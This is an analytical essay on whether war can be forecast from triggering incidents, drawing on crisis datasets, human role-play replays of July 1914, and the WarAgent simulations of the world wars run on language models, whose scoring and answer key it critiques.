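These rates apply only once a crisis exists. Rao points out that the ICB data do not include every hostile speech, border incident or provocation that never became a crisis. Suppose, for illustration, that for each violent incident that became a crisis there were nine that did not. The 52 violent triggers would then come from 520 violent incidents, of which 32, or 6 percent, led to serious clashes or war. The 76 percent would not change, because adding incidents that came to nothing does not alter the list of serious cases.

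Rao regards the restriction to crises as an advantage, because analysts are usually asked about the few pairs of states that have a quarrel. This is a fair argument for a forecaster who is called in once troops are moving and leaders are setting deadlines, but it is weaker on the day of the incident, when nobody yet knows whether there will be a crisis. The project's researchers identify triggers partly from leaders' diaries and memoirs, which a forecaster cannot consult at the time.

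Two other collections cover less severe events. Lobell, James and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Near Crises and Escalation in World Politics*, study disputes that carry no significant risk of military escalation at the time, and ask why some of them grow. Gibler and Miller (2023), in *The Militarized Interstate Confrontation (MIC) Codebook*, record confrontations from 1816 to 2014, including threats, shows of force, uses of force and wars. Their data therefore cover 1914 and the crises before it, but a confrontation must include at least one threat or military act by a state, so an assassination that no government answered with either would be left out.

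### Poland and Gleiwitz

Some of the violent triggers in the ICB data were already wars. The code for violent acts covers everything from border clashes to large-scale attacks, and Brecher and Wilkenfeld give North Korea's invasion of South Korea in June 1950 as their example of a crisis that was itself the start of a war. Knowing that this trigger led to war does not help a forecaster, because the trigger and the war were the same event. Such cases probably account for part of Rao's 61 percent. The codebook labels them, so a researcher can exclude them, and the rate for smaller incidents would presumably be lower.

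The invasion of Poland has the same defect. A simulation that starts on 1 September 1939 assumes the onset that it is supposed to predict. If all of its runs end in a war between Germany and Poland, the organiser has learned nothing about what causes wars. It can still test escalation, because on that morning it was an open question whether Britain and France would fight. An earlier start leaves more undecided:

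| Replay starts on | Already settled | Still open |
|---|---|---|
| 1 September 1939 | Germany has invaded Poland | Whether Britain and France join |
| 29 August 1939 | The pact with Stalin is signed and German divisions are at the border | Whether Hitler gives the order, and whether Poland makes concessions |
| 31 March 1939 | Germany has occupied the Czech lands and Britain has guaranteed Poland | Whether Germany attacks at all, and which side Stalin chooses |

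An early starting date alone does not solve the problem. If the organiser of the March replay tells the person playing Hitler to conquer Poland by the autumn, the organiser has built the outbreak of war into the instructions instead of the starting date.

The Gleiwitz raid came before the invasion, so it avoids this difficulty, but it was a pretext, like the other attacks staged along the border. According to History Hit's *How a False Flag Sparked World War Two*, the SS dressed six concentration camp prisoners in Polish uniforms and shot them at the customs house at Hochlinden, and staged a similar operation at a forestry lodge at Pitschen. The war correspondent Clare Hollingworth had already reported on 29 August that ten mobile divisions stood at the border. On the morning of the invasion, Hitler told the Reichstag that Poland had for months opposed a peaceful solution and terrorised people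 in the region, according to German History in Documents and Images' *Alleged War Guilt*.

Timing is the best way to tell a pretext from a trigger. In 1939 German troops were in place before the staged raid at Gleiwitz, and the raiders waited in the town for about two weeks until the invasion was ready. In 1914 the assassination of Franz Ferdinand came first, and Austria-Hungary took more than three weeks to deliver its ultimatum.

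A researcher who believed the German account would record a Polish attack that led to war. Gibler and Miller avoid this error by not coding propaganda and by checking ambiguous reports against several sources. Even when pretexts are recorded correctly, they distort the list of wars. A government that has decided to attack can stage an incident, so the share of wars that follow an incident may be close to 100 percent even though most real incidents do not lead to war.

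### Incidents that come from the quarrel and incidents that come by chance

The conditions that make war likely may also produce its trigger. A government preparing to fight moves troops, tests its opponent's defences and looks for an excuse, and all of these produce incidents. War will then often follow incidents, even if the incidents do nothing to cause it.

Suppose, as an invented example, that there are 100 disputes. In ten of them, one government has decided on war, and in nine of those ten it stages an incident first. Nobody wants war in the other 90, but nine of them have an accidental clash. All ten planned wars happen and no others do. War therefore follows 9 of the 18 incidents, or 50 percent, but occurs in only 1 of the 82 disputes without an incident. Preventing the incidents would still not have prevented any of the wars, because the governments had already decided to fight.

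The incident is still a useful warning for a forecaster because it is much more common where war is coming. But replaying the crisis without the incident is a way to find out what it caused, and in this case it caused nothing. A forecaster can get good results from triggers without knowing how wars start, so good forecasts do not prove that the triggers mattered.

Chance incidents, such as an accident or a leader's sudden illness, are no more likely to happen to countries that were about to fight anyway. If war is more common after such incidents than without them, they are probably part of the cause. The assassination at Sarajevo was only partly a matter of chance, because the plot grew out of the quarrel over the South Slavs but succeeded by luck.

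Jones and Olken (2009), in *Hit or Miss?*, used this kind of luck to measure the effects of assassinations. They collected 298 publicly reported attempts on the lives of national leaders from 1875 to 2004, 59 of which killed the leader. Attacks are more common in countries that are already in trouble, so comparing countries with and without attacks would be misleading. Jones and Olken instead compared successful attempts with failed ones. Once an attacker has fired a gun or set off a bomb, whether the leader dies is largely a matter of luck, so the two groups of countries should be alike on average before the attempt. If they differ afterwards, the death is the likely reason.

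They found that killing an autocrat led, on average, to sustained moves towards democracy. Killings also tended to intensify small-scale conflicts already under way, and there was some evidence that they shortened intense wars. These results support the general idea that small accidents can change history, but they are much weaker evidence that an assassination can start a war between states at peace.

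The study excludes Franz Ferdinand because he was an heir, not a ruler. Killing a ruler changes who makes a country's decisions, but Franz Joseph was still emperor after 28 June. The murder mattered because it removed one influential adviser and gave the others a grievance against Serbia. Another difference is that most people who attack national leaders are domestic opponents, and when a country's own citizens do the killing, its government has nobody abroad to punish.

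Even if heirs were included, comparing successful assassinations with failed attempts would answer only part of the question about 1914. Failed attempts also cause outrage, so the comparison shows what the death added but not the effect of the attack itself. For Sarajevo, it would compare the day Princip shot the archduke with one on which only the bomb went off, not with a visit without any attack. The sample is also small. If one killing in 50 were followed by a new war between states within a year, 59 killings would be followed by about one such war, too few to tell whether the killings had doubled the risk.

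### How finely to describe the trigger

A forecaster who wants the base rate for an incident must first decide what kind of incident it is. For Sarajevo, the possible descriptions include "an assassination" and "the killing of an heir by a rival's agents", and each gives a different comparison group. Brecher and Wilkenfeld use still broader categories, grouping assassinations with coups, riots and strikes as internal challenges to a government. A base rate for that category would be little help in judging Sarajevo.

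A narrower description might be an attack on a head of state by people whom a foreign government was accused of helping. The ICB data include a close match, the crisis after the murder of King Alexander of Yugoslavia. A gunman killed him in Marseille on 9 October 1934, and Yugoslavia accused Hungary of sheltering the Croatian separatists behind the plot. France and Italy took only low-level action, the League of Nations handled the complaint, and the crisis ended on 10 December without war. Three later attacks did not lead to war either. Agents of the Dominican dictator Rafael Trujillo wounded President Betancourt of Venezuela with a car bomb in 1960. North Korean agents tried to kill South Korea's president in Rangoon in 1983 and killed several of his ministers. In 1995 gunmen attacked President Mubarak of Egypt in Addis Ababa, and Egypt blamed Sudan.

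These four are well-known cases and not a complete list, and they could not establish a low rate even if they were complete. The highest rate of war that is still reasonably compatible with *n* peaceful outcomes in a row is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). At that rate, a run of *n* cases without war would still happen one time in twenty. Here is what groups of different sizes could show if none of their cases had led to war:

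| Description of the incident | Cases | War rate that could not be ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| Attempt on a national leader's life | 298 | 1 percent |
| Killing of a national leader | 59 | 5 percent |
| Attack on a head of state with alleged foreign help | 4 | 53 percent |
| Killing of a great power's heir by men linked to a rival | 1 | No estimate, because the only case is 1914 |

The large groups allow precise estimates, but most of their incidents do not resemble Sarajevo, and the small groups with closer matches would be compatible with almost any forecast.

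The choice also leaves room for bias. Forecasters can describe a new incident so that it most resembles 1914 if they expect war, or Marseille if they expect peace. Critics have made a similar complaint about how Graham Allison chose cases for his study of the "Thucydides trap", the danger of war between a rising power and a ruling one. Forecasters can reduce this bias by settling on a description before looking up how the cases ended, and by also reporting the rates for a broader and a narrower group of cases. If the rates differ a lot, the forecast depends mainly on the description.

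### Which incidents escalate

Studies of many crises can help decide which details belong in the description. The stakes matter, as does violence at the start. In Rao's figures, 69 percent of crises in which leaders saw a threat to their state's existence reached serious clashes or war, compared with 37 percent of those with less at stake. These figures need some caution, because researchers grade the threat knowing how the crisis ended, and a crisis that ended in war may look graver afterwards than it did at the start.

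The history between the two states matters too. Colaresi and Thompson (2002), in *Strategic Rivalries, Protracted Conflict, and Crisis Escalation*, found that crises between established rivals were more likely to end in war than other crises. Rivalry also changed the effect of other factors, such as the balance of military strength, the number of states involved and the issue in dispute. Thompson also compared Sarajevo to a streetcar, and this result gives his argument some support beyond 1914. A forecaster who knows what happened in a crisis but not which states were involved therefore lacks much of the information.

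Recent hostility between two states also adds to the risk. Two-thirds of the crises from 1918 to 2010 that reached serious clashes or war followed a period in which the two states had already used low-level military force against each other. Like a list of wars, that figure leaves out the crises that stayed calm. But in a comparison that includes them, earlier hostility still raised the odds of severe violence by more than half.

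It is harder to show what leaders can do once an incident has happened. *Escalation Management in the Early Stages of International Crisis* (Beardsley, Wilkenfeld and colleagues, 2024) examines when a peaceful move gets a peaceful reply. It covers 300 crises from 1963 to 2019 and treats each as a sequence of three moves: the challenger's trigger, the defender's response and the challenger's counter-response. The study codes each move as violent or non-violent, and its statistical model estimates the response and counter-response together because unrecorded factors may influence both.

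NSI (2025) published the full results, in which the data confirmed five of 18 predictions. Defenders were more likely to answer a non-violent trigger peacefully if the challenger had high military spending or many allies, or if the defender had an ally with many commitments of its own. After a peaceful response, challengers were more likely to stay peaceful if they had a good human rights record or an ally with many commitments. With 18 tests at the usual standard of evidence, about one would succeed by chance, so five confirmations provide some support, but not much. The researchers attribute the thin support to how few crises remain once they are divided among eight possible sequences of moves and then by the features of the states.

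They also list exceptions. In 2015, despite Russia's strength, Turkey shot down a Russian jet that had briefly entered its airspace. Beardsley and colleagues also acknowledge a deeper problem with the data. A state that starts a crisis has already taken its opponent's known strength into account. Strong states are therefore challenged mainly by opponents who are unusually determined or have misjudged them, so their strength may seem to matter little in the crises that do occur, even if it prevented many others.

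Gannon and Scherer (2024) studied the individual actions taken within 475 crises, using one dataset coded by people and another coded by machine. Leaders in a crisis can show resolve through aggressive acts, give ground to avoid a spiral of hostility, or focus on keeping a bargain possible. Gannon and Scherer think theories of conflict have mostly added to the confusion about which to choose, because the consequences of fighting, bargaining and signalling depend heavily on context. If they are right, no simple rule will let a forecaster predict what follows a mobilisation or a threat.

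Vasquez and Owsiak (2025), in the introduction to a book on crises between major states, study fewer cases in more detail. They compare fifteen crises since 1815, some that became wars, such as the Crimean War, and some that did not, such as the Cuban missile crisis. Including both kinds avoids the worst fault of the list of wars. But fifteen cases are too few to estimate how often crises lead to war, and the book leaves out minor incidents that never became major crises.

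*A Century of International Crisis Behavior* (Wilkenfeld, Beardsley and James, 2026) brings much of this research together, with new chapters on near crises, long-running conflicts and the measurement of escalation. Overall, the work since 2002 suggests that a forecaster should describe a new incident by whether anyone used force, how much the leaders believe is at stake, and how the two states have treated each other in recent years. The weapon and the victim's title matter only as far as they change one of these. A shooting between two rivals' border guards may therefore resemble July 1914 more than the murder of a prince does.

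## Replaying 1914 and forecasting conflicts with human players

Few incidents closely resemble the Sarajevo assassination, but researchers can replay July 1914 as often as they can find players. Political scientists tried this in the summer of 1961. Later forecasting research found that a simpler kind of role-play predicted the outcomes of many disputes better than game theorists did, but almost none of those disputes were between states.

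### The Inter-Nation Simulation

The 1961 replays used the Inter-Nation Simulation, which Harold Guetzkow developed at Northwestern University. According to the memorial web page *Harold Guetzkow*, he visited the First World War battlefields of northern France as a teenager in 1930, and the destruction deeply troubled him. According to *War and Peace (WarAgent)* (2023), a paper on simulating wars with language models, his simulation usually had five or more countries, each with several players in its government, and ran in periods of 50 to 70 minutes. In each period the players divided their country's resources between military, consumer and industrial uses and dealt with the other governments. Formulas then calculated the results, including how far each government had satisfied the groups that kept it in office.

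The formulas could affect the outcome as much as the players did. If they made a large army very unpopular at home, governments would tend to keep their armies small, and a peaceful run might reflect that rule more than the crisis. *The Inter-Nation Simulation Project* (Thorson, 1974) describes a simulation as combining the part of the world it stands for, a simplified model of that part, and the rules that run the model, so changing any one of them creates a new simulation. Rules that work well for an arms race between imaginary countries may therefore work badly for July 1914.

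### The two runs of July 1914

Hermann and Hermann (1967), in *An Attempt to Simulate the Outbreak of World War I*, describe two pilot runs at Northwestern, which a US Navy research project on deterrence paid for. The aim was to see whether the simulation would reproduce features of the real crisis. If it did, researchers would have more reason to trust it on crises that had not happened yet. The preparation had three parts:

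1. **Choosing the leaders.** The simulation represented five great powers. Hermann and Hermann looked for people who had influenced foreign policy that July and had left enough material to study. One of their French choices was Philippe Berthelot, an official who had no authority to bind his government. He ran the foreign ministry while the president and premier were away in Russia, and the acting foreign minister was a novice who relied on him. For Austria-Hungary they chose Berchtold and Conrad. The emperor was old and recovering from an illness, so he had less influence, and Conrad had left more material.
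2. **Matching the players.** They coded the leaders' personality traits from a small sample of documents, using categories from published personality questionnaires, so that they could cast students with similar traits.
3. **Disguising the crisis.** Players received a history of the international situation, statements of their country's policies, a sketch of their character, and diplomatic messages from 1914 with the identifying details masked. High school students tried out the material beforehand.

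Matching players to historical figures was the weakest part of the study. Hermann and Hermann did not check whether a second coder would have found the same traits, and they call the results tentative approximations. So if a student playing Conrad behaved unlike Conrad, it would be hard to tell whether the problem was the simulation, the casting or the description of Conrad.

The design also left Serbia out of its five countries, although Serbia's answer to the ultimatum was one of the main events of July. The Inter-Nation Simulation had no geography either, so players had little reason to copy the German attack through Belgium. The students drew their own maps, which the researchers measured for signs of changing relations between countries, but the results were ambiguous.

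Hermann and Hermann could judge whether a run agreed with history by comparing its events with the calendar of the real crisis, or by testing whether the players' behaviour followed the same general patterns as that of the real governments. Researchers at Stanford University had analysed the documents of 1914 and proposed, for example, that a government that feels threatened enough will fight even if it doubts its own strength. To test for such patterns, Hermann and Hermann's coders rated the players' messages for hostility and for statements about military capability. The coders agreed well, with reliability scores of 0.82 and 0.83, where 1 is perfect.

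Agreement between a simulation and the patterns of 1914 helps test theories of war, but it is weaker support for a forecast. Players might answer hostile messages with hostile messages, as the governments of 1914 did, and still end the crisis at a conference. The patterns also depended on which countries the researchers counted. One result from the 1914 documents was statistically significant for the five great powers, but not when Dina Zinnes, one of the Stanford researchers, included Serbia.

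The disguise did not work reliably either. When a questionnaire asked how closely the simulation resembled various historical events, most players ticked several, and Hermann and Hermann could not tell how much more it had reminded the players of 1914 than of, say, Hitler's ultimatum to Poland. Six of the nine messengers, who carried notes between the players and saw more of the simulation than they did, noticed a resemblance to the First World War. Near the end of one run, a messenger apparently mentioned it to several players. A player who recognises 1914 may try to avoid the catastrophe or may act it out, and in either case the run is weaker evidence about the situation itself.

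Two runs were too few to estimate the probability of war anyway. By the calculation used earlier for small groups of cases, two wars in two runs would be compatible with a war rate as low as 22 percent, and two peaceful endings would be compatible with a rate as high as 78 percent. Hermann and Hermann wrote that two runs could only illustrate what a larger programme might do, and they wondered whether to publish at all. They published partly because other writers were already discussing the runs, and because by 1967 nobody had carried out a more complete set.

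### The Kaiser and the Tsar as a computer program

In *The Kaiser, the Tsar, and the Computer* (1965), the political scientist Ithiel de Sola Pool and his colleague Allan Kessler used a computer program with no human players. It simulated how Wilhelm II and Nicholas II took in news during the crisis, assuming that a ruler can attend to only a few of the messages that reach him.

The program weighted each message separately for each ruler. A message counted for more if it concerned the ruler himself, came from a source he liked and trusted, or bore on something he was already doing. It counted for less if it contradicted what he believed. The ruler ignored messages with low weights and formed his picture of the crisis from the rest, so two rulers who received the same news could see the crisis differently.

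Pool and Kessler wanted to test whether known habits of attention could explain how the 1914 crisis looked from Berlin and St Petersburg. Their simulation modelled what each ruler noticed but not whether he chose war or peace, so it cannot show whether war would have broken out without the murder at Sarajevo. It is still relevant to that question because Zagare's reading of July 1914 depends on Vienna and Berlin wrongly believing that Russia would stand aside. A model of how leaders overlook unwelcome messages could help explain how such a belief persists.

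Computer programs could also replace the players in Guetzkow's Inter-Nation Simulation. *National and International Systems* (Bremer, 1970) kept the simulation's structure but used programmed rules to make the decisions. Such a program can run many times with little effort, and its decisions can't be influenced by recognising the scenario as 1914, as a human player's could. But its governments can only do what the programmer thought of, and one of the main reasons for using people is that they can do things the designer did not think of.

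### Role-play as a way of forecasting

*Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (Green, 2002) tests whether role-play is generally better than other forecasting methods. It begins with a case from 1999, when the New Zealand government split up its state electricity generator. Executives at Contact Energy, a private company, played the rival managers to predict how the new competitors would behave. The results were so different from what the executives expected that they ignored them. The role-play later proved right, and ignoring it hurt the company.

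He and J. Scott Armstrong, a forecasting researcher whose earlier experiments he built on, used six real conflicts that few people would recognise. For each they had a description of the situation and a list of possible decisions, one of which was the decision that the parties had really made. Three groups of people made forecasts:

- **Judges**, mostly students, read the description and picked the decision they thought most likely.
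- **Game theorists** did the same, by email. Of 558 whom Green contacted, 21 sent usable forecasts.
- **Role-players**, also mostly students, each read a description of one role and then of the conflict. They formed groups, met and negotiated, usually for an hour or less. The decision that a group reached was its forecast.

The role-players were right in 64 percent of their forecasts, the game theorists in 37 percent and the judges in 28 percent. Picking from the lists at random would have been right 27 percent of the time. These figures are averages across the six conflicts, weighted equally, and are based on 158 role-play forecasts by 933 people, 99 forecasts by game theorists and 207 by judges.

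One of the six conflicts raised the game theorists' score a lot. In it, a drug company's board had to decide what to do about a product called Panalba, and no player represented the consumers. Armstrong argued that this conflict should not count because opposing parties did not interact. Without it, the role-players' score falls only to 61 percent, but the game theorists' falls to 28 percent, about the same as the judges' 27 percent.

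Other critics suggested that game theory might work better for some kinds of conflict than for others. Green answered with three new conflicts of kinds that game theorists had tried to predict before. Green (2005), in *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, combines them with the five that remained, and also adds more forecasts by judges. The figures are percentages of correct forecasts:

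| Conflict | Chance | Judges | Game theorists | Role-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch artists and their government, over financial support | 17 | 5 | 6 | 29 |
| American football players and team owners, over revenue | 25 | 13 | 29 | 60 |
| Appliance maker and supermarkets, over a sales scheme | 33 | 15 | 23 | 75 |
| Two telephone companies, over a takeover | 25 | 29 | 0 | 40 |
| Managers of a steel company, over new plants | 33 | 35 | 22 | 59 |
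| An employee and her manager, over a pay grade | 25 | 35 | 43 | 60 |
| Iraq and Syria, over the Euphrates | 33 | 51 | 75 | 90 |
| Nurses and management, over pay | 33 | 64 | 50 | 82 |
| **Average** | **28** | **31** | **31** | **62** |

Role-play did better than the game theorists in all eight conflicts. If the two methods were equally good, the chance of that would be 1 in 256. When Green took the most common forecast for each conflict, role-play was right in seven of the eight and the game theorists in three. By contrast, when Green and Armstrong asked 77 academics, students and practitioners what accuracy they expected, the median answers were 50 percent for game theorists and 40 percent for role-play.

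Green's results are weaker evidence against game theory than they appear. He did not ask the game theorists to build formal models, and nothing suggests that they did. Students who rated the game theorists' explanations gave them an average of 2.2 out of 10 for applying game theory. In the 2002 study, the game theorists spent about 40 minutes on each conflict. The studies therefore compare role-play with the quick opinions of people who know game theory.

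The choice of conflicts may also have favoured one method. Green applied a check that Armstrong had used, dividing the eight conflicts into the four that the game theorists found easiest and the four they found hardest. Role-play's error rate was 49 percent lower than theirs in the easy group and 45 percent lower in the hard one, so its advantage did not depend on difficulty. But this check can't show whether role-play would do as well on kinds of conflict that are missing from the sample. In six of the eight cases, the list of possible decisions was written after the conflict was over. Someone drawing up such a list in early July 1914 might have left out a war among five great powers.

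### The only conflict between states

None of the conflicts in the 2002 study was between states, and the larger set has only one interstate conflict, the dispute over the Euphrates. By 1975 Syria had built a dam across the river and begun to fill the reservoir, which reduced the flow into Iraq. Both countries massed troops on their border, and Saudi Arabia called them together to find a peaceful solution. The question was whether Iraq would declare war or bomb the dam, or whether Syria would release more water. Syria released more water, and nine of the ten role-play groups forecast this.

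The Euphrates result is encouraging, but the case ended peacefully, so a method that always forecast peace would also have been right. The role-play may have favoured peace, since it put students in a room together after a mediator had called the parties to talk. To see whether role-play can forecast war, researchers would need to test it on crises that ended in one, with players who do not know the outcome.

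The evidence on whether players are too peaceful is mixed. In the football dispute, the players' union held a long strike, and six of the ten role-play groups forecast one, compared with 13 percent of the judges. So students playing a role will sometimes choose a costly conflict over a settlement. But *A Biased Review of Sociophysics* (2012) describes a replay of 1914 in which people played ten leaders and made more peaceful decisions than the real politicians.

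Historians criticised that replay because it relied on outdated books, which explained the war more by accident than by intention. Any replay of 1914 would face this problem, because whoever writes the players' instructions has to decide what each government wanted. Players may be more likely to look for a way out if they are told that Germany stumbled into the war than if they are told that its generals wanted one soon. Historians still disagree about Germany's intentions, and the organiser's view of them could affect the result more than whether the assassination happens.

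### Students and experienced players

Students are very different from ministers and generals, but there is little evidence on whether this matters. In Green's role-plays of the nurses' dispute, two groups consisted of people with relevant experience, such as union negotiators, managers and professional mediators. Neither had reached an agreement after an hour and a half, whereas the student groups typically took between 45 minutes and an hour. When Green asked the experienced groups what they thought would have happened next, both chose the real outcome. Sixteen of the 20 student groups also got it right.

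Both kinds of player therefore forecast the result well, but the experienced ones took longer to reach it. The delay hardly matters in a pay dispute, but it could decide the outcome of a crisis like July 1914, when armies were mobilising. A replay with students, who settle quickly, might therefore make war look less likely than it was. However, two groups are too few to show that the difference in speed is real.

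Matching players to roles made little difference in the steel company's case. In eight groups, Green assigned the role of chairman to a student who seemed a natural leader, and the financial and planning roles to students who were good with numbers. Five of these eight groups forecast the right decision, compared with five of the nine groups with randomly assigned roles. This suggests that Hermann and Hermann's effort to match personalities may have mattered less than the content of the instructions, although a steel company's investment decision is very different from a war.

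Experience did not help the game theorists either. Those with less than five years in the field were right 38 percent of the time, and the rest 29 percent. Green and Armstrong later tried to make better use of experts by having them list and rate similar past conflicts, a method they called structured analogies.

### What replays with people can add to a forecast

Hermann, Phillips and Thorson (1973), in *Theories and Forecasting in International Relations*, list several purposes of simulation and treat discovering alternatives separately from predicting outcomes. Human players are well suited to discovering alternatives. At Contact Energy, the executives learned of unexpected behaviour by their rivals, though they did not believe it. In a replay of 1914, an organiser could record how many groups think of occupying Belgrade and then stopping, as the Kaiser proposed, and how the players for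 Russia respond. If several groups find a response the organiser never considered, it is worth planning for, whatever its probability.

The share of runs that end in war reflects how much players vary when given the same instructions, and real leaders may vary more or less. If one of ten groups had forecast an Iraqi attack in 1975, the real chance would not necessarily have been 10 percent. More runs would give a more precise figure for the players, but would not bring it closer to the figure for the real governments.

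Even a fairly accurate method would have trouble predicting events as rare as war. By Rao's count, 17 percent of international crises since 1945 became full-scale wars. Suppose role-play were right 62 percent of the time, both in crises that ended in war and in those that did not. In 100 crises, it would correctly forecast about 11 of the 17 wars but also forecast war in about 32 of the 83 other crises. Its forecasts of war would be right about one time in four. That is better than the 17 percent base rate, but most would still be false alarms.

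Replays with human players could also compare three of the versions of Sarajevo set out earlier: the murder, the failed bombing and the quiet visit. None of the human replays described here did.

An organiser needs about 40 runs of each version of the simulation to distinguish reliably between one that leads to war 60 percent of the time and one that does so 30 percent of the time. With ten players in each run, three versions would take 1,200 people, more than the number of role-players in Green's 2002 study. Nobody could take part twice, because after the first run they would know what was coming.

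## Replaying the world wars with language models

With language models, an organiser can simulate a crisis without recruiting players, by giving each country's part to a copy of a model, and can repeat it as often as the budget allows. In 2023 Wenyue Hua, Lizhou Fan and colleagues at Rutgers University and the University of Michigan tried this in *War and Peace (WarAgent)*. Their program, WarAgent, replays the outbreak of both world wars and the Warring States period of ancient China. They ran it on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Claude 2. Far more capable models have long since replaced all three, so the results are better evidence about the method than about what language models can do now.

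### How WarAgent works

The 1914 version has eight agents, all copies of the same model, playing Britain, France, Germany, Austria-Hungary, Serbia, Russia, the Ottoman Empire and the United States.

1. Each agent gets a profile of its country's leadership, armed forces, resources, history, main policy and public morale. Britain's lists 0.53 million soldiers, 46 million people and the world's strongest navy. The American policy is to stay safe and rich, and to fight only for profit.
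2. The program disguises countries and events to discourage recall. Britain becomes Country B, Alsace-Lorraine becomes "two iron mines", and Franz Ferdinand becomes the king of Country A. The United States keeps its name. The designers ran two checks on whether the models were recalling 1914 anyway, and neither settles the matter.
3. Every agent reads the triggering event, a short text that starts the crisis.
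4. A series of prompts asks each agent to identify possible allies and enemies and then recommend actions. There are seven kinds to choose from: waiting, mobilising, declaring war, sending a message, and making or breaking a military alliance, a non-intervention treaty or a peace agreement.
5. A second agent, the country's "secretary", checks the plan for invalid actions and simple contradictions, such as accepting an alliance that nobody offered. If the two still disagree after four exchanges, the secretary rewrites the plan.
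6. The program records wars, alliances and treaties in a table called the Board, and mobilisation in a second record called the Stick. Each country has its own copies, which show only public actions and those directed at that country.
7. All the countries act at the same time, and the next round begins. Agents see the records, their own past actions and the last round's messages, but no older messages. There is no fixed stopping rule, and most runs last five to ten rounds.

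The triggering event differs from the real one in two ways. The text states that Serbia sent the assassins, although the Serbian government had not approved the plot, and the disguise turns the victim into a reigning monarch. Austria-Hungary's agent therefore faces a graver and clearer provocation than Berchtold did. It also represents the whole government and has no colleagues to argue with, so the replay can't show what difference it made that the assassination had removed Vienna's leading opponent of war.

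The list of actions also leaves out halfway steps such as Russia's partial mobilisation and the Kaiser's plan to stop in Belgrade. An agent can propose these in a message, but its only military actions are general mobilisation and declaring war.

In one GPT-4 run, which is printed in full, Austria-Hungary declares war on Serbia in the first round without having mobilised, although the rules require mobilisation first. In the second round, Germany declares war on Serbia, and Russia declares war on Austria-Hungary. In the third, Germany and Russia declare war on each other, and France declares war on Germany. Britain enters the war against Germany in the fourth. The two sides are roughly the historical ones, but some of the diplomacy is odd. France offers to support Austria-Hungary against both Serbia and Germany in return for help in recovering Alsace-Lorraine. The United States offers Russia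 an alliance, then breaks it in the same round that Russia accepts.

### What the scores measure

The designers compared each run with an answer key after the sixth round. For declarations of war they used the Jaccard index, which measures the overlap between two sets by dividing the number of items in both by the number in either. If the key has five declarations and a run produces three of them and no others, it scores 3 ÷ 5 = 0.6. If the run also produces two that are not in the key, it scores 3 ÷ 7 = 0.43. They scored mobilisation in the same way, using countries instead of pairs of countries. For alliances they used mutual information, which is highest when the countries form the same blocs as in the key. The scores below are averages over seven runs, out of 100.

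| Replay | Model | Alliances | War declarations | Mobilisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1914 | GPT-4 | 77.78 | 54.60 | 92.09 |
| 1914 | Claude 2 | 60.69 | 16.76 | 97.96 |
| 1914 | GPT-3.5 | 43.28 | 7.83 | 78.06 |
| 1939 | GPT-4 | 73.69 | 45.89 | 75.48 |
| 1939 | Claude 2 | 42.86 | 42.06 | 75.25 |
| 1939 | GPT-3.5 | 12.18 | 0.00 | 65.25 |

The mobilisation score for 1914 is less impressive than it looks. In the answer key, every country except the United States mobilises, so a run in which all eight mobilise gets seven out of eight right, or 87.5%. GPT-4 scored less than five points higher. Claude 2 scored higher still, although its declarations of war made little sense.

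World war broke out in every one of these runs, including the GPT-3.5 runs, in one of which Serbia fought the United States. GPT-3.5 always produced a world war despite scoring only 7.83 on declarations, so the same outcome with GPT-4 is weak evidence that GPT-4 was responding to the situation of 1914.

### Errors in the answer key

The key for 1914 is supposed to cover the period from 28 June to 4 August. Among the eight countries in the replay, these were the first declarations of war between each pair:

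| Countries | Date in 1914 | In the key |
|---|---|---|
| Austria-Hungary and Serbia | 28 July | yes |
| Germany and Russia | 1 August | yes |
| Germany and France | 3 August | yes |
| Britain and Germany | 4 August | no |
| Austria-Hungary and Russia | 6 August | yes |
| Germany and Serbia | 6 August | yes |

This list doesn't match any cut-off date. A key that stopped on 4 August should have four pairs, including Britain and Germany, and one that ran to 6 August should have all six.

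The mistake changes the scores of individual runs. By its fifth round, the printed run had eight pairs of countries at war, including all five in the key, so it would score 5 ÷ 8, or 0.63. One of the three pairs counted as errors is Britain and Germany, whose war did begin on 4 August. The other two are wars that Britain and France began against Austria-Hungary about a week later. The same run would score 0.75 against a complete key up to 6 August and 0.5 against a correct key up to 4 August.

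Correcting the key would probably lower GPT-4's average. GPT-4 reproduced the war on the continent fairly well but mostly missed Britain's entry. In all seven runs, Austria-Hungary fought Serbia and Russia, and Germany fought Russia. France and Germany went to war in five runs, but Britain and Germany did so in only one. A likely reason is that WarAgent has no Belgium for Germany to invade.

The alliance key has a similar problem. It lists Britain and France as allies, although Britain was not yet committed to France in July 1914. In every GPT-4 run, Britain and France formed an alliance, which was scored as correct. But a run in which Britain joins France early cannot reproduce Germany's hope that Britain would stay neutral.

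The 1939 replay starts with the German invasion of Poland, so it takes the outbreak of war as given. Poland is not one of the simulated countries. In the published round, Britain sends France a message about the struggle of the Free French Forces, which did not exist until after France's defeat in 1940. Knowledge of later events entered the replay through either the profiles or the model's training.

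### Changing the trigger

In one experiment, WarAgent replaced the assassination of Franz Ferdinand with three other scenarios and ran GPT-4 three times on each. In the first scenario, "nothing special happened". In the second, Germany sank a British ship, killing ten people, and each government blamed the other. In the third, Russian troops killed hundreds of Austro-Hungarian soldiers in a fight for control of the Dardanelles.

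| Trigger | Runs | Runs with war | 95 percent interval for the war rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No event | 3 | 0 | 0–71 percent |
| Naval incident | 3 | 1 | 1–91 percent |
| Austro-Russian clash | 3 | 2 | 9–99 percent |
| Assassination | 7 | 7 | 59–100 percent |

The designers do not report these intervals, which show the range of war rates consistent with so few runs. The intervals for the three invented triggers overlap almost completely.

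The clearest difference is between the assassination and no event. Those two versions produced ten runs, and the three peaceful ones all came from the version with no event. If the trigger made no difference, the chance of that would be 1 in 120. The same calculation gives 1 in 15 for the assassination against the naval incident, and 3 in 10 for the assassination against the Austro-Russian clash. So the data support the claim that GPT-4 was more warlike after the assassination than with no event. They do not show that the clash was more dangerous than the naval incident, or less dangerous than the assassination.

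Three runs per trigger are too few to rank the triggers. Suppose one trigger led to war in all three of its runs and another in none. If three of the six runs were going to end in war whatever the trigger, a split that complete, in either direction, would happen by chance one time in ten.

The simulated wars also differed from one another. In the naval run, Germany declared war on Britain, and France and Austria-Hungary joined in, but Russia signed non-intervention treaties with both Britain and Germany. The Dardanelles trigger is also a poor counterfactual, since it puts Austria-Hungary in control of a strait that belonged to the Ottoman Empire. Tetlock and Belkin's advice to alter as little known history as possible would rule it out. The failed bombing that Franz Ferdinand survived would have been a better choice because it needs no change to the map.

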